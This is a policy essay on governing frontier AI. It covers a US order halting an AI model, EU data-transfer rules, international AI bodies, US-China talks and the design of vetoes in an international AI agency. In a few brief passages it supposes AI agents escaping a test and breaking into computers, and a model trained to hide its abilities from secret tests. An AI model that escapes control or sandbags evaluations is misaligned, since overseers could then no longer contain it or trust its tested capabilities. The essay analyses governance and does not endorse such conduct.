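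Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The tests focus on content, especially political content. A 2024 technical standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The authorities can also block foreign services that break the rules. The assessment and registration rules do not cover models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in China.

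In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, while people elsewhere went on using it. The European Commission's power covers a much larger market, so a developer might change a model everywhere to avoid losing European customers. But if the developer is willing to give up those customers, the Commission cannot stop it from selling the model in Brazil or Japan.

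The state where the developer is based can stop a release, because it has authority over the company's managers and usually over many of its computers. The table shows who can stop access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

| State | American developer's model | Chinese developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Can stop it everywhere | Can keep it out of the American market |
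| China | Can keep it out of the Chinese market | Can stop it everywhere |
| EU | Can keep it out of the EU market | Can keep it out of the EU market |

The entries marked "everywhere" describe practical power more than settled law. The American order in June took effect everywhere only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. If developers start checking nationality, a similar order could switch a model off for everyone except Americans. It would then do less to prevent misuse, because hackers also live in the United States, and more to reserve the best models for one country. A request like the one to OpenAI can cover Americans too, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

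A state gets a veto over a model's release by hosting its developer, whether or not the state is dominant. The United States has more of these vetoes than any other state because so many leading developers are American. These vetoes don't depend on help from allies, as its chip controls do. But neither the United States nor China can stop the other's developers, so both governments would have to take part in a veto that covered all the most capable models.

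### Where the veto fails

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The June order is a partial counterexample. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on computers it controlled, so one letter was enough to cut off every user within hours. R Street's objection is much stronger for open-weight models. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) notes that these have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can recall the copies. In January 2025 the Italian authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download and run its open-weight models.

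Open-weight models also trail the best closed models by only a few months, according to Epoch AI in May 2026 and the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The two averages differ partly because some of the strongest open-weight models in the earlier years came from an American company, Meta.

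A government's hold, like a leader's pause, is useful only while the lead lasts. If open-weight models are four months behind, holding back a closed model for three weeks gives software companies three extra weeks to fix weaknesses that the model could find. But in the last two months of a six-month hold, anyone could download an equally capable model. The real limit may be somewhat longer than four months, because benchmarks can overstate the ability of open-weight models tuned to do well on them, and because a hold slows any rival that was training on the closed model's answers.

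A short delay is most useful if defenders can use the model in the meantime. That was the purpose of giving Mythos 5 to selected organisations. But the order of 12 June also applied to them, so for two weeks they could not use the model to look for weaknesses in their own software. The GPT-5.6 launch was better designed in this respect, because about 20 organisations could use the model from the start while the government examined it.

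Models that a developer uses only internally are harder to control. American employees of Anthropic could legally have kept using both models throughout June. The American review period is the 30 days before a developer plans to give a model to outsiders, so it never starts for a developer with no such plans. The European rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, and the Chinese approval rules to services for the public. None of the three states has a reliable way to stop a company from using a dangerous model to attack others or speed up its own AI research, unless the government learns of the use and finds another law that applies.

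### A fast power with few safeguards

The American government acted within three days of the launch, and Anthropic complied within a few hours. The European process has more steps and would almost certainly take longer. The American speed would be a great advantage if a model could help thousands of people break into hospitals or banks, but it came partly from skipping the stage at which officials explain themselves and hear the other side. The government could have objected earlier, because its testers had spent weeks before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, together with the British government's AI Security Institute and others.

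Lutnick's order targeted only Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic had sued. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

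This does not prove that the order was a punishment. The Commerce Department negotiated over technical safeguards and lifted the controls within three weeks, which fits a real security concern better. The request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also suggests that officials were worried about the models themselves. But because Lutnick gave no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified or vindictive, and a future official who wanted to punish a company could send the same letter.

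The unpublished framework creates a similar problem for smaller developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and the right want the White House to publish it, and that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. There is some reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. There is much less reason to hide who decides, how long the decision may take and how a company can appeal.

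Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the order, provided that outside experts assess the model and the law guards against political favouritism. Anthropic and the administration therefore disagree less about whether a state should have a veto than about what should constrain its use.

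Allies had no process, and the order applied to British users in the same way as to Russian ones, even though British officials had helped test Fable 5. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on a few powerful AI tools, according to Rambler's *Один запрет США вызвал тревогу в Европе и Канаде*, which cites Bloomberg.

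European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order regardless of its contracts. Only a commitment from the American government could have helped, and getting one would have required leverage such as the trade threats Röttger proposed.

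Europe's own developers are a long way behind. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that the French company Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years, and that Europe lacked the data centres and electricity to support new competitors. In the short term, an ally that wants a model no foreign government can switch off has to run an open-weight one, and many of the best are Chinese.

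## Data rules and international AI bodies that no single state leads

European governments could not keep Fable 5 running in June 2026, but they have had real influence over how American companies use Europeans' personal data. No state dominates data as the United States dominates chips, yet countries have built detailed rules on sending data abroad. Data is therefore a good test of whether a regime for one of AI's inputs can exist without a dominant state.

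### How the EU decides which countries may receive data

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, a company can send personal data out of the EU without special safeguards only if the European Commission has found the destination's protection "adequate". The Commission looks at the country's privacy law, the independence of its regulator, and how much data its police and intelligence agencies can take. It then consults Europe's data protection authorities and a committee of member states. Stopping the decision takes a large majority of member states, so no single one can veto it. The Commission has approved Japan, South Korea, Argentina and Britain. To send data to countries it has not approved, companies mostly rely on standard contracts in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

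The United States has twice failed the EU's test of "adequate" data protection. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, an Austrian law student named Max Schrems complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. The EU's Court of Justice agreed in 2015 and struck down Safe Harbour, a deal under which American companies certified their own compliance with privacy principles. The court held that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU, and that Europeans had no legal remedy against American surveillance.

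The two governments replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield in 2016, adding an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints. In 2020 the court struck that down too, because American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not give orders to intelligence agencies. President Biden then limited surveillance by executive order and created a review body whose decisions bind the agencies. The Commission approved a third deal on that basis in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in 2025, though the French politician who had challenged it appealed. Any president can revoke Biden's order, so the third deal may not last either.

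This is cooperation in Keohane's strict sense, because both governments changed what they were doing. It also undermines the idea that the leading AI power must lead on data, since the United States made most of the changes.

The EU's power to block data transfers has been weaker in practice than on paper. This counts against calling it the hegemon here, as a defender of hegemonic stability theory might. Between 2020 and 2023, companies kept sending data under standard contracts even though there was no valid EU-US deal. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for doing so and gave it five months to stop, but the third deal took effect less than two months later. The EU also could not get Congress to narrow the main US surveillance law, which Congress renewed in 2024.

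### American and Chinese limits on data exports

The EU's rules protect privacy, whereas the American and Chinese rules are mainly about national security. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive data to a short list of rivals. It applies above yearly thresholds that depend on the kind of data, such as 100 Americans for genetic data, 1,000 devices for precise location data, and 10,000 people for health or financial data. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, reviews exports of "important data" to any country, and of personal data above its own thresholds.

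| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Any personal data | Sensitive data in bulk, and some data related to the government | "Important data", and personal data on more than 1 million people (10,000 if sensitive) |
| Destinations | Every country, unless approved | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela | Every country |
| Who decides | European Commission, subject to the courts | Justice Department | Cyberspace Administration |

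Suppose a carmaker has recorded the movements of 20,000 cars in each of these three places and wants to train one driving system on all of them. It can send the European records to an American company that has joined the 2023 deal. It needs a government security review to take the Chinese records out of China. It cannot sell the American records to a Chinese company, and can let a Chinese supplier handle them only under strict security requirements. The carmaker may well give up and train separate systems. This can happen simply because each government enforces its own rule at home, without any of them having to defeat another.

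The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum tries to reduce that cost. Its nine members are Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. A company pays an approved auditor to check its privacy practices and gets a certificate that members recognise. The scheme began in the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC, which works by consensus, so China or Russia, both APEC members, could have stopped the scheme from admitting countries outside the region. The founders avoided that veto by setting up a separate forum in 2022, which launched its own certificates in 2025. But certification is voluntary and does not override national law, and the EU does not accept it in place of an adequacy decision. The United States was also the Forum's main promoter, so the Forum is weak evidence that countries can cooperate without a leader.

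### Market power and its limits

In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford identifies three rival rule-makers. The United States leaves most matters to the market, China puts the state first, and the EU starts from individual rights. Each tries to spread its model abroad while in conflict with technology companies, and none can impose its model on the other two.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford explains how the EU can set rules for the world without anyone else's agreement. Its market is too large for most companies to leave, its regulators are capable and strict, and its consumers cannot move elsewhere to escape the rules. Companies will then follow European rules everywhere as long as that costs less than making a separate version for Europe. If better software makes a separate version the cheaper option, only Europeans will get the product that follows EU rules.

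AI services are often easy to split by region. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 but held it back from the EU until December because of European rules, while people elsewhere used it. Bradford's mechanism is therefore stronger for a company's internal data systems, which are expensive to duplicate, than for an online service that can check where a user is. Like the Commission's power over models, it works only on companies that want European customers.

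The Trans-Pacific Partnership is also a rare test of what happens to data rules when a leading state leaves. This trade agreement among twelve countries included American-backed rules that, with some exceptions, barred members from blocking data flows or forcing companies to store data locally. The United States withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven members suspended more than twenty provisions that had mattered mainly to the United States, but they kept the data rules. The agreement took effect at the end of 2018, and Britain has since joined.

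The regime has been easy to maintain because its members can exclude a country that breaks the rules and keep trading. But in 2023 the United States also dropped its support for data-flow rules at the World Trade Organization. The next year, middle powers Australia, Japan and Singapore still led about eighty members to an agreed text on electronic commerce without Washington, but it left out binding rules on cross-border data flows.

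### Training data

Rules on training data differ even more, because most countries are applying older copyright laws to a new use. The EU lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, and the AI Act requires them to publish a summary of what they trained on. Japan allows copying for data analysis unless it would unreasonably harm the owner. The United States has no special rule, so judges decide case by case what counts as fair use. In June 2025 one judge found that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. China requires developers of AI services offered to the public to use lawful sources and respect copyright.

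A developer can exploit these differences by training where the law is most permissive and selling the model elsewhere. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected a claim by Getty Images against Stability AI. Getty had dropped its complaint about the training itself, for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain, and the judge held that a model that does not store copies of its training images is not an infringing copy. The EU has tried to close this gap by expecting developers who sell there to respect European opt-outs wherever they train, but outsiders find it very hard to check what went into a finished model. So training-data rules, unlike transfer rules, hardly amount to an international regime, and so far they have mainly determined who gets paid.

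### The bodies governments have built for AI

Several international bodies now deal specifically with AI. They can meet without a leading state's permission, but none can stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

| Body | Members | How it decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, at most two from any country | The General Assembly appoints them by vote; they assess evidence but may not prescribe policy | Appointed in February 2026 |
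| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Discussion, which the co-chairs summarise | First meeting set for Geneva in July 2026, the next for New York in 2027 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founders, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China | Agreement among the institutes | Joint tests of models since 2024 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open to states worldwide; signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States | Every party must accept an amendment | Opened in September 2024; at the end of 2025 it still lacked the five ratifications it needs |
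| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal, with a headquarters in Shanghai | No voting rule in the original announcement | Proposed in July 2025 |

The two UN bodies come from a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. The resolution excludes military uses, so the panel cannot assess some of the most dangerous applications. The following February, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States could have vetoed the decision in the Security Council, but no state has a veto in the Assembly. It could easily accept the defeat, however, because the experts have no power over American companies.

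The institutes' network does more practical work. In its first joint exercise, members tested the same open-weight model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Such joint testing is necessary because two governments cannot enforce a shared limit on dangerous abilities if their tests give different answers about which models exceed it. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that reflects its role of measuring models without regulating anyone.

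The Council of Europe's convention is the only item in the table that would be binding. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments use AI. But it exempts national security and defence, and lets each party choose how to address the risks from private companies. The United States signed it under Biden but has not ratified it. Even if every signatory ratified it, the convention would not set a limit on what a frontier model may do.

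The American government opposes stronger international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. VOA's November 2026 article *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. This objection to a common authority leaves room for direct deals between governments, which Washington has pursued with Beijing.

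### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports this as their first AI dialogue, but it was the first only under the current trade mechanism. Officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time of the 2026 talks.

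Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The summit closed without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House added that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

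A crisis channel between the United States and China needs reporting rules and technical staff as well as a phone line. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

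In that case, the American government might know within hours that an American company's agents had escaped from a test. Chinese officials would see only an attack from American servers. A quick message could prevent them from retaliating if they believed it, but they might not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls.

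On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handled much of the preparation, said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The next day, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when negotiations would start.

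Bessent was more specific, describing in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military operations or joint guardrails. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained the military agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

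The military understanding so far seems closer to what Keohane calls harmony than to cooperation, which requires states to adjust their policies. Pentagon policy already required human judgement over the use of force, and in 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but there is no sign that either army has changed its plans because of it.

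Neither side gained a veto over the other. If Chinese officials learn that an American company is about to release a model they consider dangerous, they can raise it in the dialogue, but the company can still release the model. The United States is in the same position with Chinese developers. Neither has promised to delay a training run, admit inspectors or ask for consent. The United States also kept its power to restrict China's access to chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new restriction took effect on the day the two presidents met.

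VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China would allow. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to concede much. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead. If so, incident reports suit Washington much better than limits, because they require the leading country to give up very little.

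### Overlapping bodies

Political scientists call a set of partly overlapping bodies with no hierarchy among them a regime complex. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment expect AI governance to take this form, because no one institution could handle problems as different as military use, technical standards and access for poor countries. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued in 2024 that strengthening the existing weak complex is more realistic than founding a powerful new agency, and Roberts, Taddeo and Floridi made the case again in 2026. Brookings also favours a distributed system, and adds that governments can adjust it as the technology changes.

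The practical advantage of having separate bodies is that one government's refusal does not stop all the work. The safety institutes can test models together without China, and the UN appointed its panel despite American opposition. In a single organisation that worked by consensus, either government could have blocked both the joint testing and the panel.

The same freedom lets powerful states choose whichever body suits them. The political scientist Daniel Drezner warned in 2009 that overlapping institutions can favour great powers, which have the lawyers and diplomats to move an issue from one forum to another. The United States works with allies on testing and with China on incidents while rejecting UN control. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to be the main channel, with its American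 dialogue alongside. China has also proposed an organisation of its own in Shanghai. Each country can resist excessive demands from one body by pointing to its support for another.

Chatham House doubts that rivals can trust each other on military limits, and that doubt applies to a regime complex too. More meetings will not create that trust, and bodies that depend on consent will avoid the subject. The record to late 2026 fits this view. The UN resolution leaves out military AI, the Council of Europe's convention exempts it, and the one understanding that covers it is unwritten. But the record does not show that a hegemon would do better, since it would face the same rivalry.

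According to a 2026 analysis from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, framing AI governance around the United States and China hides the work of other states. After Shenzhen, Trump portrayed the two countries as the only leading players, Global Times reports. But Costa Rica and Spain negotiated the UN bodies, and Singapore has led joint tests of models in several languages. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit at which sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below their own thresholds. In January 2026 the EU and Brazil approved each other's data protection, creating one of the largest areas of free data flow without American or Chinese involvement.

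Data rules and international bodies show that states can write AI rules without a single leader, but they are weaker evidence that states can enforce those rules without one. South Korea could get a commitment from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, but only China could enforce it. Middle powers have the most influence when they control something others want, such as a large market or memory chips, and the least when they can only host meetings.

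### Information, standards and binding limits

Information is the easiest thing to supply without a leading state, because a few willing contributors are enough. More than thirty countries have nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026, and the report came out anyway. Losing American support does more harm when a study needs unpublished test results from American companies, which another government cannot easily obtain.

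Rivals can also agree on technical standards. American and Chinese experts both take part in the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. A draft standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither country can block one alone. In 2023 the committee published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Companies adopt it without an enforcer because customers ask for it. But customers are unlikely to ask a developer to abandon its most powerful model, so the same incentive would not support a limit on training.

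None of these bodies has imposed a binding limit on frontier models. One reason may be that a country benefits from the safety other countries' limits provide even if it accepts none itself. Under data rules, by contrast, the EU can block transfers of personal data to a country that protects it badly. A limit on frontier models also has to cover the leading developers, and the states where they are based have refused to give anyone else the power to stop them.

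## How a veto among states could be designed and justified

If governments wanted an international body that could stop a training run or a release, they would have to decide what its veto covers, who holds it, what happens by default while a state uses it, whether other states can override it, and when it expires.

### What the veto covers

A body can reserve vetoes for a few decisions and make the rest by majority vote. An AI agency might vote on whether a company may release a particular model, which tests developers must run, whether inspectors may enter a suspicious data centre, and how to punish a violation. A state with a veto over releases can block a rival's model. With a veto over inspections, it can keep inspectors out of its own data centres while voting to send them into everyone else's. Which decisions a veto covers therefore matters as much as which states hold it. In 1946,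 Baruch tried to remove the veto specifically over punishment.

### Who holds it

The UN Charter names five states as permanent members of the Security Council and gives each a veto. A resolution on anything but procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. The veto does not depend on a state's money, population or army. The Charter still lists the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist in 1991, and Russia uses its seat and veto. Any amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, so none of them can lose its veto without its consent.

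The United States can veto a few decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), although the fund's articles do not name any veto holder. Each member's votes depend mainly on its quota, the money it commits to the fund. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and these decisions, such as changing quotas or amending the articles, need 85%, so they cannot pass without it. Most other decisions, including loans, need only a simple majority, so the United States can lose.

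Amendments originally needed 80% of the votes, and the members raised this to 85% in 1978 as the American share declined. The United States would lose its veto if its share fell to 15%, unless the members raised the threshold again. A group of states can also hold this kind of veto. The members of the European Union together have about a quarter of the votes, so they could block the same decisions if they all voted against them.

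A veto at the IMF can block a change even if no member votes against it. In 2010 the members agreed, with the American government's support, to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change could not take effect until Congress approved it at the end of 2015. A state with a veto in an AI body could likewise block an urgent limit if its legislature was slow to approve it.

Votes in an AI body could be proportional to each state's share of AI compute, but this would give the leader much more than a veto. With 72% of the votes, roughly its share of recent compute, the United States alone could pass anything that needed a two-thirds majority. China, with about 10%, would have a veto only if decisions needed more than 90%.

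### How the threshold distributes vetoes

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes. Each can vote yes or no, so there are 16 possible combinations. A state's vote is decisive if the proposal passes with it and would fail without it. A state's Banzhaf index is the number of combinations in which its vote is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all four states.

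| Votes needed | States with a veto | A | B | C | D | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | None | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8 of 16 |
| 65 | A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 5 of 16 |
| 85 | A, B and C | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 2 of 16 |
| 86 | All four | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 of 16 |

A proposal that needs 65 votes passes with the support of A and B, of A, B and C, of A, B and D, of A, C and D, or of all four. A's vote is decisive in all five cases, B's in three, and C's and D's in one each, so A has half of the ten decisive votes.

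A higher threshold gives more states a veto and weakens the leader. A is the only state with a veto as long as the threshold is above 60 and no higher than 75. Above 75, B can also block proposals, so A is no longer the only state that the others have to satisfy. At 85, B and C are as powerful as A, although A has twice as many votes as C. D's 15 votes never matter at that threshold, because a proposal passes if A, B and C all support it and fails if any of them objects. Raising the threshold to 86 gives D a veto too.

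The index treats every combination as equally likely, which isn't true when states are allied. If D always voted with A, the two would have 55 votes and would win every simple majority. The index also doesn't distinguish the power to pass a proposal from the power to block one. A has half of the decisive votes at both of the lower thresholds, but B, C and D can outvote A only at the lowest.

### What easy and hard decisions cost

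The last column of the table shows that fewer proposals pass when more states hold a veto. *The Calculus of Consent*, by the economists Buchanan and Tullock, examines how the cost of reaching a decision depends on the share of the group that has to agree. It weighs this cost against "external costs", which Econlib's online edition of the book defines as costs that a person expects to bear because of other people's actions that he does not directly control.

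A rule that lets decisions pass easily reduces the effort of deciding but exposes each member to decisions it strongly opposes. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that letting one person decide for everyone is the most efficient rule if only the effort of deciding counts. Unanimity protects every member from harmful decisions, but the members would have to bargain over everything, and according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023), a government bound by it would do very little.

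The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it differs between decisions. A high threshold makes sense for publishing a model's parameters, because publication is irreversible and a member that loses the vote can never repair the damage. A simple majority is enough for choosing test questions, since the members can replace a bad set the next month.

AI complicates this reasoning because the members can also cause harm by failing to act. If a developer releases a dangerous model that nobody has banned, the harm to other countries is also an external cost. Unanimity protects a state from being outvoted by the other members, but it doesn't protect the state from developers whom the members could not agree to restrain.

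### What happens by default

A veto keeps the default in place, so its effect depends on what the default is.

| Proposal | What happens if one state vetoes it |
|---|---|
| Allow a training run that needs permission | The run does not take place |
| Forbid a training run that is otherwise legal | The run goes ahead |
| Lift a permanent limit | The limit stays |
| Renew a limit that is about to expire | The limit ends |

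Suppose a motion needs 85 votes to pass and each of the four states is as likely to vote yes as no. If the motion is to allow a large training run, the run goes ahead in 2 of the 16 possible combinations of votes. If the motion is to forbid the run, it goes ahead in 14, even though the states, the number of votes each holds and the threshold are the same.

Founders can also choose a temporary default, such as letting an agency's director stop a training run for a month while the members decide. Without such a default, deadlock would favour whoever is already building the model, and in laboratory experiments, committees with a veto holder did take longer to decide. But this gives the director a great deal of power, and repeated one-month stops could amount to a ban that no member had voted for.

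### Whether the others can override it, and when it expires

No UN body can reverse a Security Council veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of each veto to debate it, which makes the vetoing state explain itself but doesn't change the result. A stronger rule would let the other members pass the proposal anyway, by a larger majority or after a delay. In the four-state example with a threshold of 65, B, C and D might be able to overrule A together after three months. A could then use its vote to delay a limit on its developers, but not to prevent one.

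The delay would have to be shorter than the few months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Otherwise, a decision to block a closed model's release would usually come too late to matter.

Expiry dates raise a similar problem to defaults. Suppose a state's veto lasts ten years, after which the members are to agree on new voting rules. If the old rules continue until they agree, the holder can keep its veto by rejecting every replacement, whereas it has to bargain if the veto lapses on the date. The UN Charter provides for a review conference, but the members have never held one.

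### An AGI project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States and its allies build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. It defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on the satellite organisation that the United States at first led with a veto. Forethought presents the plan as a tentative best guess.

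The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% of the equity would go to all countries in good standing, meaning roughly those that do not attack the members or train very large models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

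| Decision | Rule | What the United States could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple majority of votes | Pass it or block it |
| Major, in the main proposal | Two thirds of votes and of founding members | Block it |
| Major, in the draft treaty | Two thirds of votes | Block it, and possibly pass it |
| Decrypting the models | Two thirds of founding members | Neither |

Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to publish its parameters, and what goals and constraints to train into it. Under the main proposal, six of the nine founders would also have to agree, so any four could block a deployment even if they had only a few per cent of the votes. Forethought's draft treaty omits this second requirement. Without it, the other eight founders could not block a major decision by themselves, because blocking takes more than a third of the votes and they have only 15% between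 them.

Selling shares to companies could also let the United States pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. If companies bought all 23% that was for sale, and the project counted only equity that carried votes, the American 52% of equity would become 67.5% of the votes (52 out of 77), just over the two thirds required. The drafters could prevent this by measuring the two thirds against all equity, or by keeping the test that counts founders.

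The United States would also have enough votes to decide some important matters alone by simple majority. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, which is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore refuse other members' requests and grant its own, subject to the project's checks that the model could not automate AI research.

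Physical controls would limit the American majority. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand would have a stronger veto over the data centres than its votes could give it. Forethought wants the switches and the encryption to guard against the United States seizing the project once it has built AGI. These safeguards would work only if American engineers and soldiers inside the data centres could not disable them first.

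According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions would secure most of the benefits of an international project, while the United States ran it day to day. The United States would spend less time and effort reaching agreement, but its allies would be protected only if those few decisions included the ones that could hurt them.

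The arrangement would be temporary. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States could block new terms with its 52%, and AGI might greatly increase its bargaining power. An ally that expected this would do better to settle now what happens if the deadline passes without agreement.

### A halt with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have almost the opposite aim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. Their draft agreement would stop the most capable models from advancing, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not exist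 yet.

| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The ban would start at about a quarter of the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. That is a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's project would start requiring permission. In the middle band, each of the two powers could veto any run in any member country, including the other power.

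An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would run the agreement from day to day, but either council member could veto its decisions. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and any it approved would take effect for everyone. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

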